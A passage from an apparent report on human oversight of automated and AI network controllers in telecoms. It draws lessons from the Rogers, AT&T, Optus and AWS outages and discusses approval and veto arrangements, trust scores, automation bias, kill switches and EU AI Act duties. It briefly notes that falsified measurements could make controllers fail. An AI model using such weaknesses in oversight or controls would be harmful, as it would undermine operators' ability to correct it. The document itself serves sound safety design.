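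The next element in the network lacked controls to contain the error, so it passed the faulty traffic on. This triggered what the FCC calls protect mode, an automated response meant to stop a fault from spreading to other systems. Protect mode shut down all network connections and disconnected every device. The outage began three minutes after the change, affected voice and 5G data services on more than 125 million devices, and blocked over 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to emergency services.

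Engineers took close to two hours to undo the change, but full service took at least 12 hours to return. Once protect mode ended, every phone tried to re-register at the same time, which overloaded the registration systems. If such a system could handle 5,000 registrations a second (an illustrative figure), 125 million devices would need almost seven hours even if every first attempt succeeded. In practice, phones that fail to register try again, which adds to the load.

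Rogers handled phone registration better than AT&T, which had a protective shutdown but no adequate plan for ending one. Rogers had learned from an outage in April 2021 to limit how many phones could register at once, and it did so again in July 2022. But it had not fully extended its improvements from 2021 to the core network that failed in 2022.

### When a working mast blocks emergency calls

Both outages left phones connected to radio masts that could not complete their calls. A phone without service can normally make an emergency call through any network in reach. At Rogers, the radio network kept running without a core, so many phones did not switch to a competitor. Some newer phones searched for another network, and some calls got through on Rogers' older 2G and 3G equipment. At AT&T, phones in emergency-only mode could reach help only if they had connected to another company's mast.

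For these callers, switching the masts off might have been safer. Earlier sections used the rule "never switch off the last cell covering a hospital" as an example of a good policy, and it is sound while the core works. During an outage like Rogers', though, it could stop the system from switching off a cell to let phones at the hospital find another network. Keeping the cell on could still be right if no competitor covers the hospital or if the old equipment connects some calls.

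The rule is a proxy for the actual goal, that anyone in the hospital can call for help. An engineer writing the rule should also state that goal and specify what the system should do when the cell has power but calls fail. That decision requires information about other operators' coverage, which a controller that measures only its own network doesn't have.

### Routers that isolated themselves at Optus

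In November 2023, the kind of protection that Rogers lacked brought down the Optus network. About 90 routers isolated themselves to avoid an overload of routing information, according to an Optus submission to the Australian Senate quoted in iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. The limits that triggered this were default settings.

The outage began at 4:05 a.m., according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, and Optus had largely restored the network by 4 p.m. The outage affected about 10 million people, as ABC's *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024) reports, and almost 2,700 people tried and failed to reach the emergency number.

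Each router protected itself as its settings required. Isolating one overloaded router is reasonable if others can take over its traffic, but about 90 isolated themselves at once. Together, the Rogers and Optus cases show that a limit on routes is useful, but that the operator also has to decide what a router does when it reaches the limit. The router could reject the extra routes and keep those it already has, or it could disconnect. Rejecting the extra routes may leave some destinations unreachable, but it would probably preserve most of the service.

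Optus argued that it could not control the surge in routing information and that neither the equipment vendor nor outside experts had warned it about the limits. BTW Media reports that the Australian communications regulator, ACMA, rejected this as an excuse. The same information had passed through several other layers of Optus's network without making routers there isolate themselves, and Optus had conceded that the network should have coped. ACMA held that Optus was responsible for poor configuration even if the vendor had not warned it. Presumably an operator could not escape responsibility for a learned controller by blaming its supplier either, although the ruling did not concern AI.

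Optus later told the Senate committee that it had reconfigured its routers and was "fully confident" that this type of failure could not happen again, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. The new settings may well prevent another such failure, but they did not prevent the failed emergency calls of September 2025, which had a different cause.

### Automation without a person in the loop at AWS

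Outside telecoms, automated processes conflicted at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. Many services in its Northern Virginia region failed, starting with the database DynamoDB. InfoQ (2025) reports that AWS traced the problem to a hidden defect in the automated system that manages DynamoDB's DNS records, which translate the database's name into a network address. Without a correct record, other software could not find the database.

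Two components maintained these records. According to Resiliency Architect's *AWS N. Virginia Region Service Disruption* (2025), a planner monitored the system and produced plans, and an enactor applied them. The defect was a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the order in which processes finish. In a typical race, one process checks that its plan is current and then stalls. Another process applies a newer plan, and then the first resumes and overwrites it with the old one. A clean-up routine may then delete the old plan's records, although they are now in use. The directory can end up wrong even if every step is correct by its own rules.

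Belter and Głąbowski's proposal to re-check the assumptions behind a decision addresses this type of fault, but a plan can still become outdated if the process waits between checking it and applying it. The check and the change therefore need to happen as a single step, or the equipment has to reject any plan older than the one it already holds.

As at AT&T, the failure lasted much longer than the original fault. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the database errors lasted from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m., but the whole event continued until 2:20 p.m. because other systems had failed too. For example, the software that spreads connections across servers produced errors until 2:09 p.m.

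AWS switched off both components worldwide until it could fix them, according to Particle News. It could do this because the service can run without them for a while. An operator should check whether its network can also run without its control loops. If a network depends on frequent automatic adjustments to stay stable, switching off a faulty controller could cause a second failure.

### Which failures a cognitive network would worsen

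The four outages suggest at least four ways a network can fail despite having safeguards. An operator can test a cognitive network for each.

| Failure | Where it happened | Test before giving the system more authority |
|---|---|---|
| Success relaxes the safeguards | Rogers | After a run of easy successes, propose a change that could cut off a region and see whether it still needs review |
| The safe state removes an essential service | AT&T, Optus | Trigger the fallback everywhere at once in a digital twin and count failed emergency calls |
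| Recovery depends on the failed network | Rogers | Cut the management connection in a drill and time how long engineers take to regain access |
| A fault spreads faster than people can react | Rogers, AT&T | Measure how far a bad change gets before monitoring detects it |

A cognitive network would probably worsen the first failure most. At Rogers the rating fell over several weeks, which gave people time to question it. A control loop that acts every 15 minutes can accumulate five successes in 75 minutes. If the system gains authority automatically as its record improves, it could reach a rare and dangerous type of change on the strength of many harmless ones. This is hard to notice because giving more authority to a system with a good record looks like good practice. (The next section considers how much a run of successes proves.)

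A cognitive network adds more safe states, such as shields, fallback controllers and rollbacks, to the protections already in the equipment. Engineers usually test these for one site at a time. For example, a fallback might restart a cell when its measurements stop arriving, taking it out of service for two minutes. Neighbouring cells can serve most of the users if only one cell restarts. But if a fault in the central data collector stops measurements from 1,000 cells, they all restart together and no neighbours are left. The system should limit how many cells can enter the fallback at once, and treat missing measurements from many cells as a probable fault in the collector.

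Recovery could get harder if the software that diagnoses faults depends on the network it is diagnosing. Xona Partners notes that operators are moving management systems and parts of their core networks to cloud platforms. If a reasoning engine ran in a public cloud, the operator would lose access to it when the cloud or the connection to it failed. Engineers would then have to work without the engine on a network whose recent configuration they had not chosen. A separate management network, copies of recent changes at the operations centre and regular practice in running the network by hand would help. Rogers ran drills before the outage, but they did not reveal that staff would be unable to contact each other.

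A good automated system can undo a bad change faster than a person, but only if it detects the problem in time. A rollback trigger that requires two 15-minute readings may suit a small dip in one cell's coverage, but it would act far too late in a case like AT&T's, where the network failed within three minutes.

Staged release may not contain such a fault either. Rogers' failure began with a change to a single distribution router, the equivalent of a trial at one site, but the routes spread from there to the whole core. A trial limits damage only if its effects stay near the site, which is roughly true of antenna tilt but not of routing. Failures can also be widespread when every cell runs the same learned controller, because a flawed update can make them all fail under the same conditions. An attacker who can falsify the measurements that controllers use could also trigger some of these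 failures deliberately.

### Would automated checks have stopped the errors?

People made the mistakes at Rogers and AT&T, so the cases can also be used to argue for more automation. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), the FCC concluded that following established practices, all of which had existed for almost a decade or longer, could probably have prevented AT&T's outage or made it less severe. AT&T knew that a colleague should review such changes, but it had no barrier to stop changes that hadn't been reviewed.

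Conventional software, without AI, can provide that barrier more reliably than a written procedure by refusing to load a change unless the record contains a second person's approval. AT&T has since adopted procedures that prevent maintenance work from going ahead without confirmation of the required reviews. At Rogers, a conventional program could have counted the routes that would reach the core without the filter and compared the total with the number the routers could hold.

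Andy Ellis, a partner at an investment firm, goes further in SC Magazine's *AT&T outage blocked more than 25,000 emergency calls, says FCC*, arguing that people often trigger such failures because operators do not use programs to generate their configurations. Generated configurations would avoid many typing and copying errors, but an error in the program would appear in every configuration it produced. In *Verizon Outage Reignites Reliability Concerns*, the consultancy Forrester argues more modestly that automation and AI can detect problems earlier and simulate changes in advance but will not prevent every outage.

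The reply is convincing for checks that add a barrier, but less so for automation that removes one. At Rogers, the change skipped human review and testing because of an automated judgement in the approval process. At AWS, the errors in the records came from the automated system meant to keep them correct. Before buying an automated check, an operator should ask whether a good result lets a change skip other checks. If it does, an error in the new check can let a faulty change bypass the others too.

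After the outage, Rogers introduced a new risk algorithm that would have rated the change as high risk. Under the new algorithm, laboratory testing can lower a change's rating. Such testing is better evidence that a change is safe than the success of unrelated phases, provided the laboratory resembles the live network. Xona Partners considers the algorithm more thorough but complex, and notes that Rogers will only learn how well it works by using it. Xona Partners also advises Rogers to keep auditing its new automation tools, because errors or poor data could lead them to cause outages.

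### Why AI incidents may go unreported

The lack of confirmed outages caused by AI is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because many still have limited authority and they often tune radio cells, where a mistake affects hundreds of people instead of millions. Their use is growing. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Verizon will deploy Ericsson's network controller nationwide, along with AI-based rApps that detect anomalies, explain their causes and optimise cells.

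Outage reporting rules focus on large failures. In the United States, a mobile operator generally has to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes, equivalent to 30,000 users for half an hour. Other criteria also apply, such as a possible effect on an emergency call centre. A learned controller that tilts an antenna badly and leaves 300 people without a signal for four hours every evening would cause a loss of 72,000 user-minutes an evening, less than a tenth of the threshold. If each evening counts as a separate outage and no other criterion applies, the operator would not have to report the problem, even if it continued for months.

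When an operator does report an outage, the public usually does not see the report. The FCC presumes outage reports to be confidential, partly to protect sensitive network information, which is reasonable because a detailed account of how to crash a national network could help an attacker. But this also means that other operators learn mostly from the few cases that a regulator investigates and publishes, and even those may leave out details. For example, the public version of the Rogers review omits how the new risk algorithm works, so other operators cannot copy it or check it for mistakes.

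The reports also depend on what operators know and choose to disclose. Optus first reported that its September 2025 failure had affected 10 emergency calls, but 605 people had been unable to get through. Rogers produced a comprehensive analysis of its April 2021 outage but not of the much larger one in 2022. A company that describes a failure only as a "software issue" may not yet know whether a learned model was involved, especially if it keeps poor records of the model's decisions.

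Regulators could improve this without publishing network diagrams. They could ask operators to state whether software proposed, approved or carried out the change, whether any of that software used a learned model, and which checks the change had passed or skipped. The decision records described in the previous section would contain most of the answers. In the Rogers case, the most useful entry would have been the one showing that a risk algorithm had removed the requirement for a laboratory test.

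Operators should report near misses too, perhaps as annual totals. If a shield blocks a change that would have cut off a town, there is no outage to report, but other operators that use the same controller would benefit from knowing. The totals need to include the number of automated changes, because ten harmful changes in a million is a much better record than five in a thousand. Publishing only the incident counts would give operators a reason to classify AI failures as something else.

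## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

A network makes too many changes for a person to approve every one, though an operator might want that after a case like Rogers', where an algorithm let a dangerous change skip its checks. If a control loop makes one decision per cell every 15 minutes on 10,000 cells, it makes 960,000 decisions a day. At one minute each, checking them would take 2,000 engineers a full eight-hour shift. The operator therefore has to choose which kinds of action a person sees and what that person can do about them.

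### Four ways to share control

| Arrangement | What the system does | What the person does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends a change | Makes the change or ignores the advice | Nothing changes |
| Approval | Prepares a change and waits | Approves or rejects it | Nothing changes |
| Veto | Makes the change unless somebody stops it | Watches, and can stop or reverse it | The change goes ahead |
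| Acting alone | Makes changes within set limits | Sets the limits and reads the records later | The change goes ahead |

The industry has names for two of these. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report from an association led by mobile operators, uses "human in the loop" when people have a role inside an automated loop, such as approving changes. It uses "human on the loop" when people have a role only in exceptional circumstances. The second term could describe an engineer who watches every change on a screen or one who is asleep at home but can be reached by phone. A contract with a supplier should therefore specify who is watching and how long they have to react.

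The last column of the table matters most when nobody is available to respond, such as in the middle of the night. If the system wants to switch off a cell to save energy and nobody answers, the cell stays on and uses a little more electricity, so requiring approval is sensible. If the system wants to restart a cell that has already failed, waiting for an answer prolongs the failure, so it is probably better to let the system act unless a person vetoes the restart.

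A veto is useful only if a person can notice the problem and act before the harm is done. AT&T's outage began three minutes after the change that caused it, which left little time to intervene. A controller running a 10-millisecond loop makes 100 decisions a second, so an engineer can switch it off but cannot veto individual decisions.

### For and against acting alone

Speed is the most obvious argument for letting the system act alone. Some control loops run too fast for a person to review, and in slower ones human review can still be the slowest step. NGMN writes that in fault management at Level 3, requiring human oversight of major decisions adds delay and contributes to longer disruptions for customers.

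Volume also limits how much people can review. The 126,000 anomalies a month at Indosat's operations centre amount to about one every 20 seconds. If an engineer spent five minutes on each, the work would take 10,500 hours a month, or about 65 engineers working full time. If the system handled 80% and escalated the rest, 13 engineers would be enough. People also make mistakes, as AT&T and Optus found, so adding a person does not always make a change safer.

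Some actions could cause harm too widespread or too permanent for the decision to be left to software. Someone whose emergency call fails may not be able to try again, as they could with a slow download. Human slowness also limits the damage from mistakes. An engineer who misjudges antenna tilt might degrade service at a few sites in a morning, while software with the same misjudgement could degrade it at 1,000.

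Responsibility is also less clear when nobody approved the action. NGMN holds operators accountable for everything their agents do. Customers and regulators therefore know whom to blame, but not which employee should have prevented the failure. In TelecomTV's *Orange exec outlines the three ingredients for production-grade AI* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet, who heads cloud and software engineering at Orange, argues that AI outputs need to connect to real operational decisions and accountable business owners.

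Adding an approver can make it harder to assign blame fairly. An engineer who has 30 seconds to approve a change in an unfamiliar part of the network takes the blame for a fault they had no real chance to find. It would be fairer to hold the person who set the system's limits responsible for what it does within them, and to hold an approver responsible only if they had the time and information to judge the change.

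### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help to decide which changes a person should review. Review pays when

d × p × L > c

where d is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer would catch, p is the chance that a change is faulty, L is the loss if a faulty change goes ahead, and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average.

Suppose a review costs 50 and catches half of all faults, and one change in 1,000 is faulty (all figures are illustrative). For a change to one cell, with a possible loss of 2,000, a review prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 0.001 × 2,000 = 1. This is far less than the review costs, so the operator should automate the change. For a routing change in the core network, with a possible loss of 50 million, a review prevents an average loss of 25,000 and is well worth its cost.

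Both p and d should describe the changes that reach the reviewer. If automated checks have already removed nine in ten faults, p falls to 0.0001 and reviewing the core change saves 2,500 instead of 25,000, which is still worthwhile. But the remaining faults may be subtle ones that a person is more likely to miss, so d could fall too.

The cost of review includes the cost of waiting. Suppose the core change is a repair, customers are already without service at a cost of 3,000 a minute, and approval takes 15 minutes. The delay costs 45,000, more than the 25,000 the review saves. On these figures the system should make the repair at once, although an operator may reasonably refuse to accept even a small chance of adding a 50 million loss to an existing outage. To avoid the delay, the operator can test certain repairs in a drill, such as restoring the last working configuration, and approve them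 in advance.

The rule also depends on people being able to put a value on the loss. If an action could leave a hospital unreachable, the operator should require review no matter how low p or how high c is. As with the weights and rules discussed earlier, that case needs a fixed requirement.

### Allowing for a poorly known risk

The probability p is usually the hardest number to estimate, because serious failures are rare and a new controller has little history. Instead of guessing it, engineers can calculate how high p must be for a review to be worthwhile. For the cell change, that threshold is 50 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000), or 5%. Engineers can reasonably believe that fewer than one in 20 routine tilt changes is faulty, even without a precise estimate. For the core change, the threshold is 2 in a million, and no operator could be confident that its routing changes are faulty less often than that.

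It is often easier to establish how far the damage from a change could spread, and how quickly the network can reverse the change, than to estimate its chance of failure.

An error that causes a small loss at one cell can cause a large loss when it is repeated at many. The cell change was not worth reviewing when it affected one cell. But if a controller is about to make the same change at 10,000 cells, and one error would affect them all, the possible loss is 20 million and a review prevents an average loss of 10,000. The operator should then have a person approve the whole campaign once, which would be worthwhile even if it took several days of work. Approving each cell's change separately would cost 500,000, and each request would look harmless on its own.

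Being able to reverse a bad change reduces the loss it causes. Suppose a change would cause a loss of 2,000 through ten hours of poor service at 200 an hour. Rolling it back after 30 minutes would cut the loss to 100. For changes like this, spending on faster detection does more good than spending on reviewers. This does not hold for a change that can bring down the core network within minutes, because equipment may not recover when the old settings are restored.

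Combining the two gives a rough starting point.

| | Damage stays within a few cells | Damage can spread across a region |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible within minutes | Act alone within limits, such as tilting an antenna by 1 degree | Approve the campaign once, then release it in stages with a veto, such as new energy-saving limits on 1,000 cells |
| Slow or impossible to reverse | Approval, such as moving a clinic's service to another data centre | Laboratory test and approval by two people, such as deleting a routing filter in the core |

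An operator should classify a change by the harm it could do if it went wrong, rather than by its purpose. Rogers deleted the filter to tidy a configuration, so judged by its purpose, the change would seem to belong in the top left of the table.

### What a run of successes proves

In Ericsson's cognitive layer, the operator chooses how much risk or uncertainty triggers an escalation. Niemöller and colleagues suggest that once the system has earned people's trust by proposing many good actions, the operator can let it make more decisions without approval. People treat new colleagues the same way, and this is reasonable up to a point, but the number of good actions needed depends on what could go wrong.

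Suppose a system has made n changes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce the run at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. After five successes it is 45%. In other words, a system that fails almost half the time could still have produced that record. After 300 successes it is about 1%.

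The table applies the review rule to these bounds, with the same illustrative values of d and c as before. It shows the average loss a review would prevent if the failure rate were equal to the upper bound from the record.

| Successes without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Saved by reviewing a cell change | Saved by reviewing a core routing change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 451 | 11.3 million |
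| 59 | 5.0% | 49.5 | 1.2 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.9 | 248,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 25,000 |

If a review costs 50, 59 successes justify dropping it for the cell change. The core routing change would need about 1.5 million successes, so 3,000 are far too few, and an operator is never likely to make that many changes. The upper bound is deliberately cautious, and the true failure rate is probably lower. But for the most damaging changes, a good record cannot replace review, and the operator needs other evidence, such as a laboratory test or a proof that the change cannot exceed the equipment's limits.

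The formula is valid only for independent changes of the same kind. Rogers' five earlier phases were different kinds of change, so they did not justify even the weak conclusion in the first row. Independence is also easy to overestimate. If a controller made 300 tilt changes over ten evenings, and those made on the same evening tend to succeed or fail together, the record is closer to ten independent successes than to 300, and the upper bound is then 26%.

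Human review can also make a system seem more reliable than it would be on its own. Suppose the system made 320 proposals, engineers rejected 20 as harmful, and the other 300 went well. Without review, the system might have failed 20 times, or about 6% of the time. Before removing the reviewer, the operator should count each rejected proposal as a failure unless someone can show that it would have been harmless.

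The count should restart when the system changes. NGMN warns that an agent that once passed certification may no longer pass after it learns and adapts. It still recommends giving agents more autonomy when they perform consistently well, using scores that combine several aspects of performance and can fade with time. Fading reduces the weight of old evidence, but an operator also needs a separate score for each kind of action to avoid repeating Rogers' mistake.

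Ericsson's suggestion could also lead an operator to count the same successes twice. Under the review rule, the system should escalate when the expected loss, p × L, exceeds c ÷ d, which is 100 in this example. That threshold depends on how much a review costs and how well it works, and a run of successes changes neither. The successes are evidence about p, and the cognitive layer's predictor already learns from the results of past actions, so relaxing the threshold as well would count them again. A record of accurate predictions could justify a smaller allowance for the model's uncertainty, but that is a narrower reason than general trust.

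The operator should reduce autonomy quickly after a failure. One failure in 300 changes raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 1.0% to about 1.6%. But if that failure revealed a fault that every cell shares, the average is a poor predictor of the next change, and the operator should require approval again until engineers understand the cause.

### How reviews fail

The rule depends on an accurate value for d, and approval by habit can reduce d to almost nothing. If one proposal in 1,000 is faulty, an engineer who reviews 40 a day sees a faulty one about every five weeks. After weeks of sound proposals, the engineer may naturally stop reading them closely. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. For a change with a possible loss of 200,000, a drop in d from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the value of a review from 100 to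 10, which is less than the review costs. The operator still pays the reviewer and may have relaxed other checks because it relies on the review.

Operators can measure d by adding proposals with known faults to the queue and having the software discard any that reviewers approve. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted faults, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

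Reviewers also need information that did not come from the system. In Ericsson's design, the technician sees the situation, the proposals and the predictions. If the coverage map is out of date, as it was for cell 7, a prediction based on it will look fine, and even a careful engineer will approve the wrong change. A recent measurement from the neighbouring cell would help the engineer more than a longer explanation.

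Too many alarms can overwhelm even a conscientious reviewer. Suppose an engineer can handle 12 approval requests an hour and a storm produces 60 an hour (illustrative figures). After two hours, 96 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait eight hours. By then the network has changed and the proposed action may be dangerous. Each request should therefore have an expiry time, after which the system withdraws it or moves to a safe default that people agreed on in advance. The system should also combine requests with the same cause, so that one failed transport link doesn't produce a request for every cell it serves.

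NGMN reports that many of the interfaces engineers need to approve, supervise and stop agents do not exist today. It also finds that current industry frameworks contain too little guidance on how engineers should receive escalations and check or override an agent's decisions, which could lead to inconsistent safety practices.

Engineers' skill is harder to monitor than a queue of approval requests. If the system handles all routine faults, engineers see only the difficult ones and get less practice. Evidence from aviation suggests this concern is real. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that continuous use of automated flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged more manual flying. Network engineers don't have to react as quickly as pilots, but they may have to rebuild a failed core network without the software that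 normally diagnoses it.

Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, who led the NGMN project, told Fierce Network's *NGMN* that supervising groups of agents will change various operations jobs and that operators should start training people now. That training should include working without the agents. For example, an operator could have each team diagnose and repair faults by hand for one shift a month, and record whether the repairs take longer than a year earlier.

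### What operators advise in 2026

In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Orange's Ensarguet describes a gradual progression from assisting people to recommending actions, then acting within defined boundaries, and eventually orchestrating operations across domains. The operator has to earn trust and prove business value at each step, and autonomy is not a goal in itself.

Moving from recommendations to bounded action gives the system more authority over the same work, but the last step, moving across domains, lets it do damage in more of the network. An agent that has tuned radio cells safely has not shown that it can manage the core safely, so an operator following this path should probably return to recommendations whenever it adds a domain.

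NGMN also recommends starting in a supervised mode and increasing autonomy as trust grows. Its main safeguards cover each stage of an action.

| Stage | Safeguard | Point to check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Narrow permissions that expire when the task ends | Whether an agent can obtain wider permissions through another agent |
| Before the action | A test on a network digital twin | Whether the twin uses the same outdated records as the agent |
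| Before the action | Guardrails that check both the request and the resulting command | Whether they still work when the agent's output is malformed |
| During the action | Monitoring that can contain the agent and roll back changes | Whether it reacts before the damage spreads |
| During the action | A kill switch, which people or preset limits can trigger | Whether the network can run without the agent |
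| After the action | Logs and audits that update the agent's trust score | Whether the score separates different kinds of action |

NGMN specifies that a kill switch must not crash the system. The system should shut down in an orderly sequence that protects the live network and saves its logs. This is sensible, but an orderly shutdown takes time, so engineers also need to check whether the agent can still make changes during it, which NGMN's list does not cover. The safest design would block new changes immediately and then complete the rest of the sequence.

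Reindl and Klas describe how an agent might also stop because its budget has run out. Operators are trying to limit what they spend on language models. A company can tell an employee who has used up the month's allowance to wait, but doing the same to an agent that runs a live service could disrupt that service. Operators should therefore have a tested fallback for an exhausted budget, as for any other loss of the agent.

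They also consider provable identities and narrow permissions essential once several agents work on a live network, though not for a trial with one agent. Without them, an operator could not tell which agent acted or whether anyone had approved it for use. NGMN does not know how far operators have introduced such identities.

An earlier NGMN guide, reported in Computer Weekly's *AI-driven operating model key to cloud-native, autonomous networks*, defines five levels of AI adoption and matches them to an operator's experience of running network functions as cloud software. It sets out the technology, skills and organisational culture required at each level. This is useful for operators whose plans consider only the software, because they can buy an agent much faster than they can train people to supervise it.

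NGMN's members want to keep people involved, and they accept some risk. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, Vodafone's head of research and development, Luke Ibbetson, said that safe deployment at scale requires appropriate human oversight, among other things. NGMN's chairman, Laurent Leboucher of Orange, said that operators will have to take controlled risks as part of learning. All this advice reflects operators' experience and interests, and NGMN presents it as guidance, not as the result of trials. It is a good checklist, but it does not show that a network with all these safeguards fails less often.

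### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, the law may also require human oversight. The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Its list of these systems, Annex III, includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that this entry applies only to systems that meet several conditions together, including being intended for use as a safety component. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), "critical infrastructure" refers to the essential services of organisations designated as critical under a separate EU directive, so an operator should first check whether it has been designated.

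Most of the AI described in earlier sections is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages trouble tickets among its examples of systems without a direct safety function. Its example of a high-risk system is AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

There is some doubt about whether controllers that can cut off emergency calls count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can be a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure can endanger people or property, even if it has no safety purpose. The Commission classifies a certain traffic-light controller as high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. A faulty network controller could stop people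 from calling an ambulance, yet the Commission puts network optimisation outside the high-risk entry. An operator can rely on that example for ordinary tuning, but should be more careful with a system that decides when to shut down cells or isolate routers.

The guidance could still change. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and they are still labelled a draft on the page of examples.

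Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The amount of oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every network change, so a veto could be enough if a person can use it in time.

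These duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the core requirements stayed the same. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the new date is fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

High-risk systems already in use before that date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This could be awkward for learned controllers, which engineers retrain often. An operator would benefit from recording what each update changes and why it considers the system high-risk or not.

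### Evidence to demand before widening autonomy

Before an operator moves a type of action from approval to veto, or from veto to acting alone, it should ask for:

- the number of independent successes and failures for that type of action since the last update, with rejected proposals included
- a test showing how far a faulty change spreads before monitoring detects it
- a timed rollback, carried out once with the normal management connection cut
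- the share of planted faults that reviewers catch now, to show what the operator would lose by removing them
- a drill in which staff stop the controller and run the network without it
- the name of the person who answers for the new limits, and the results that would make that person tighten them again
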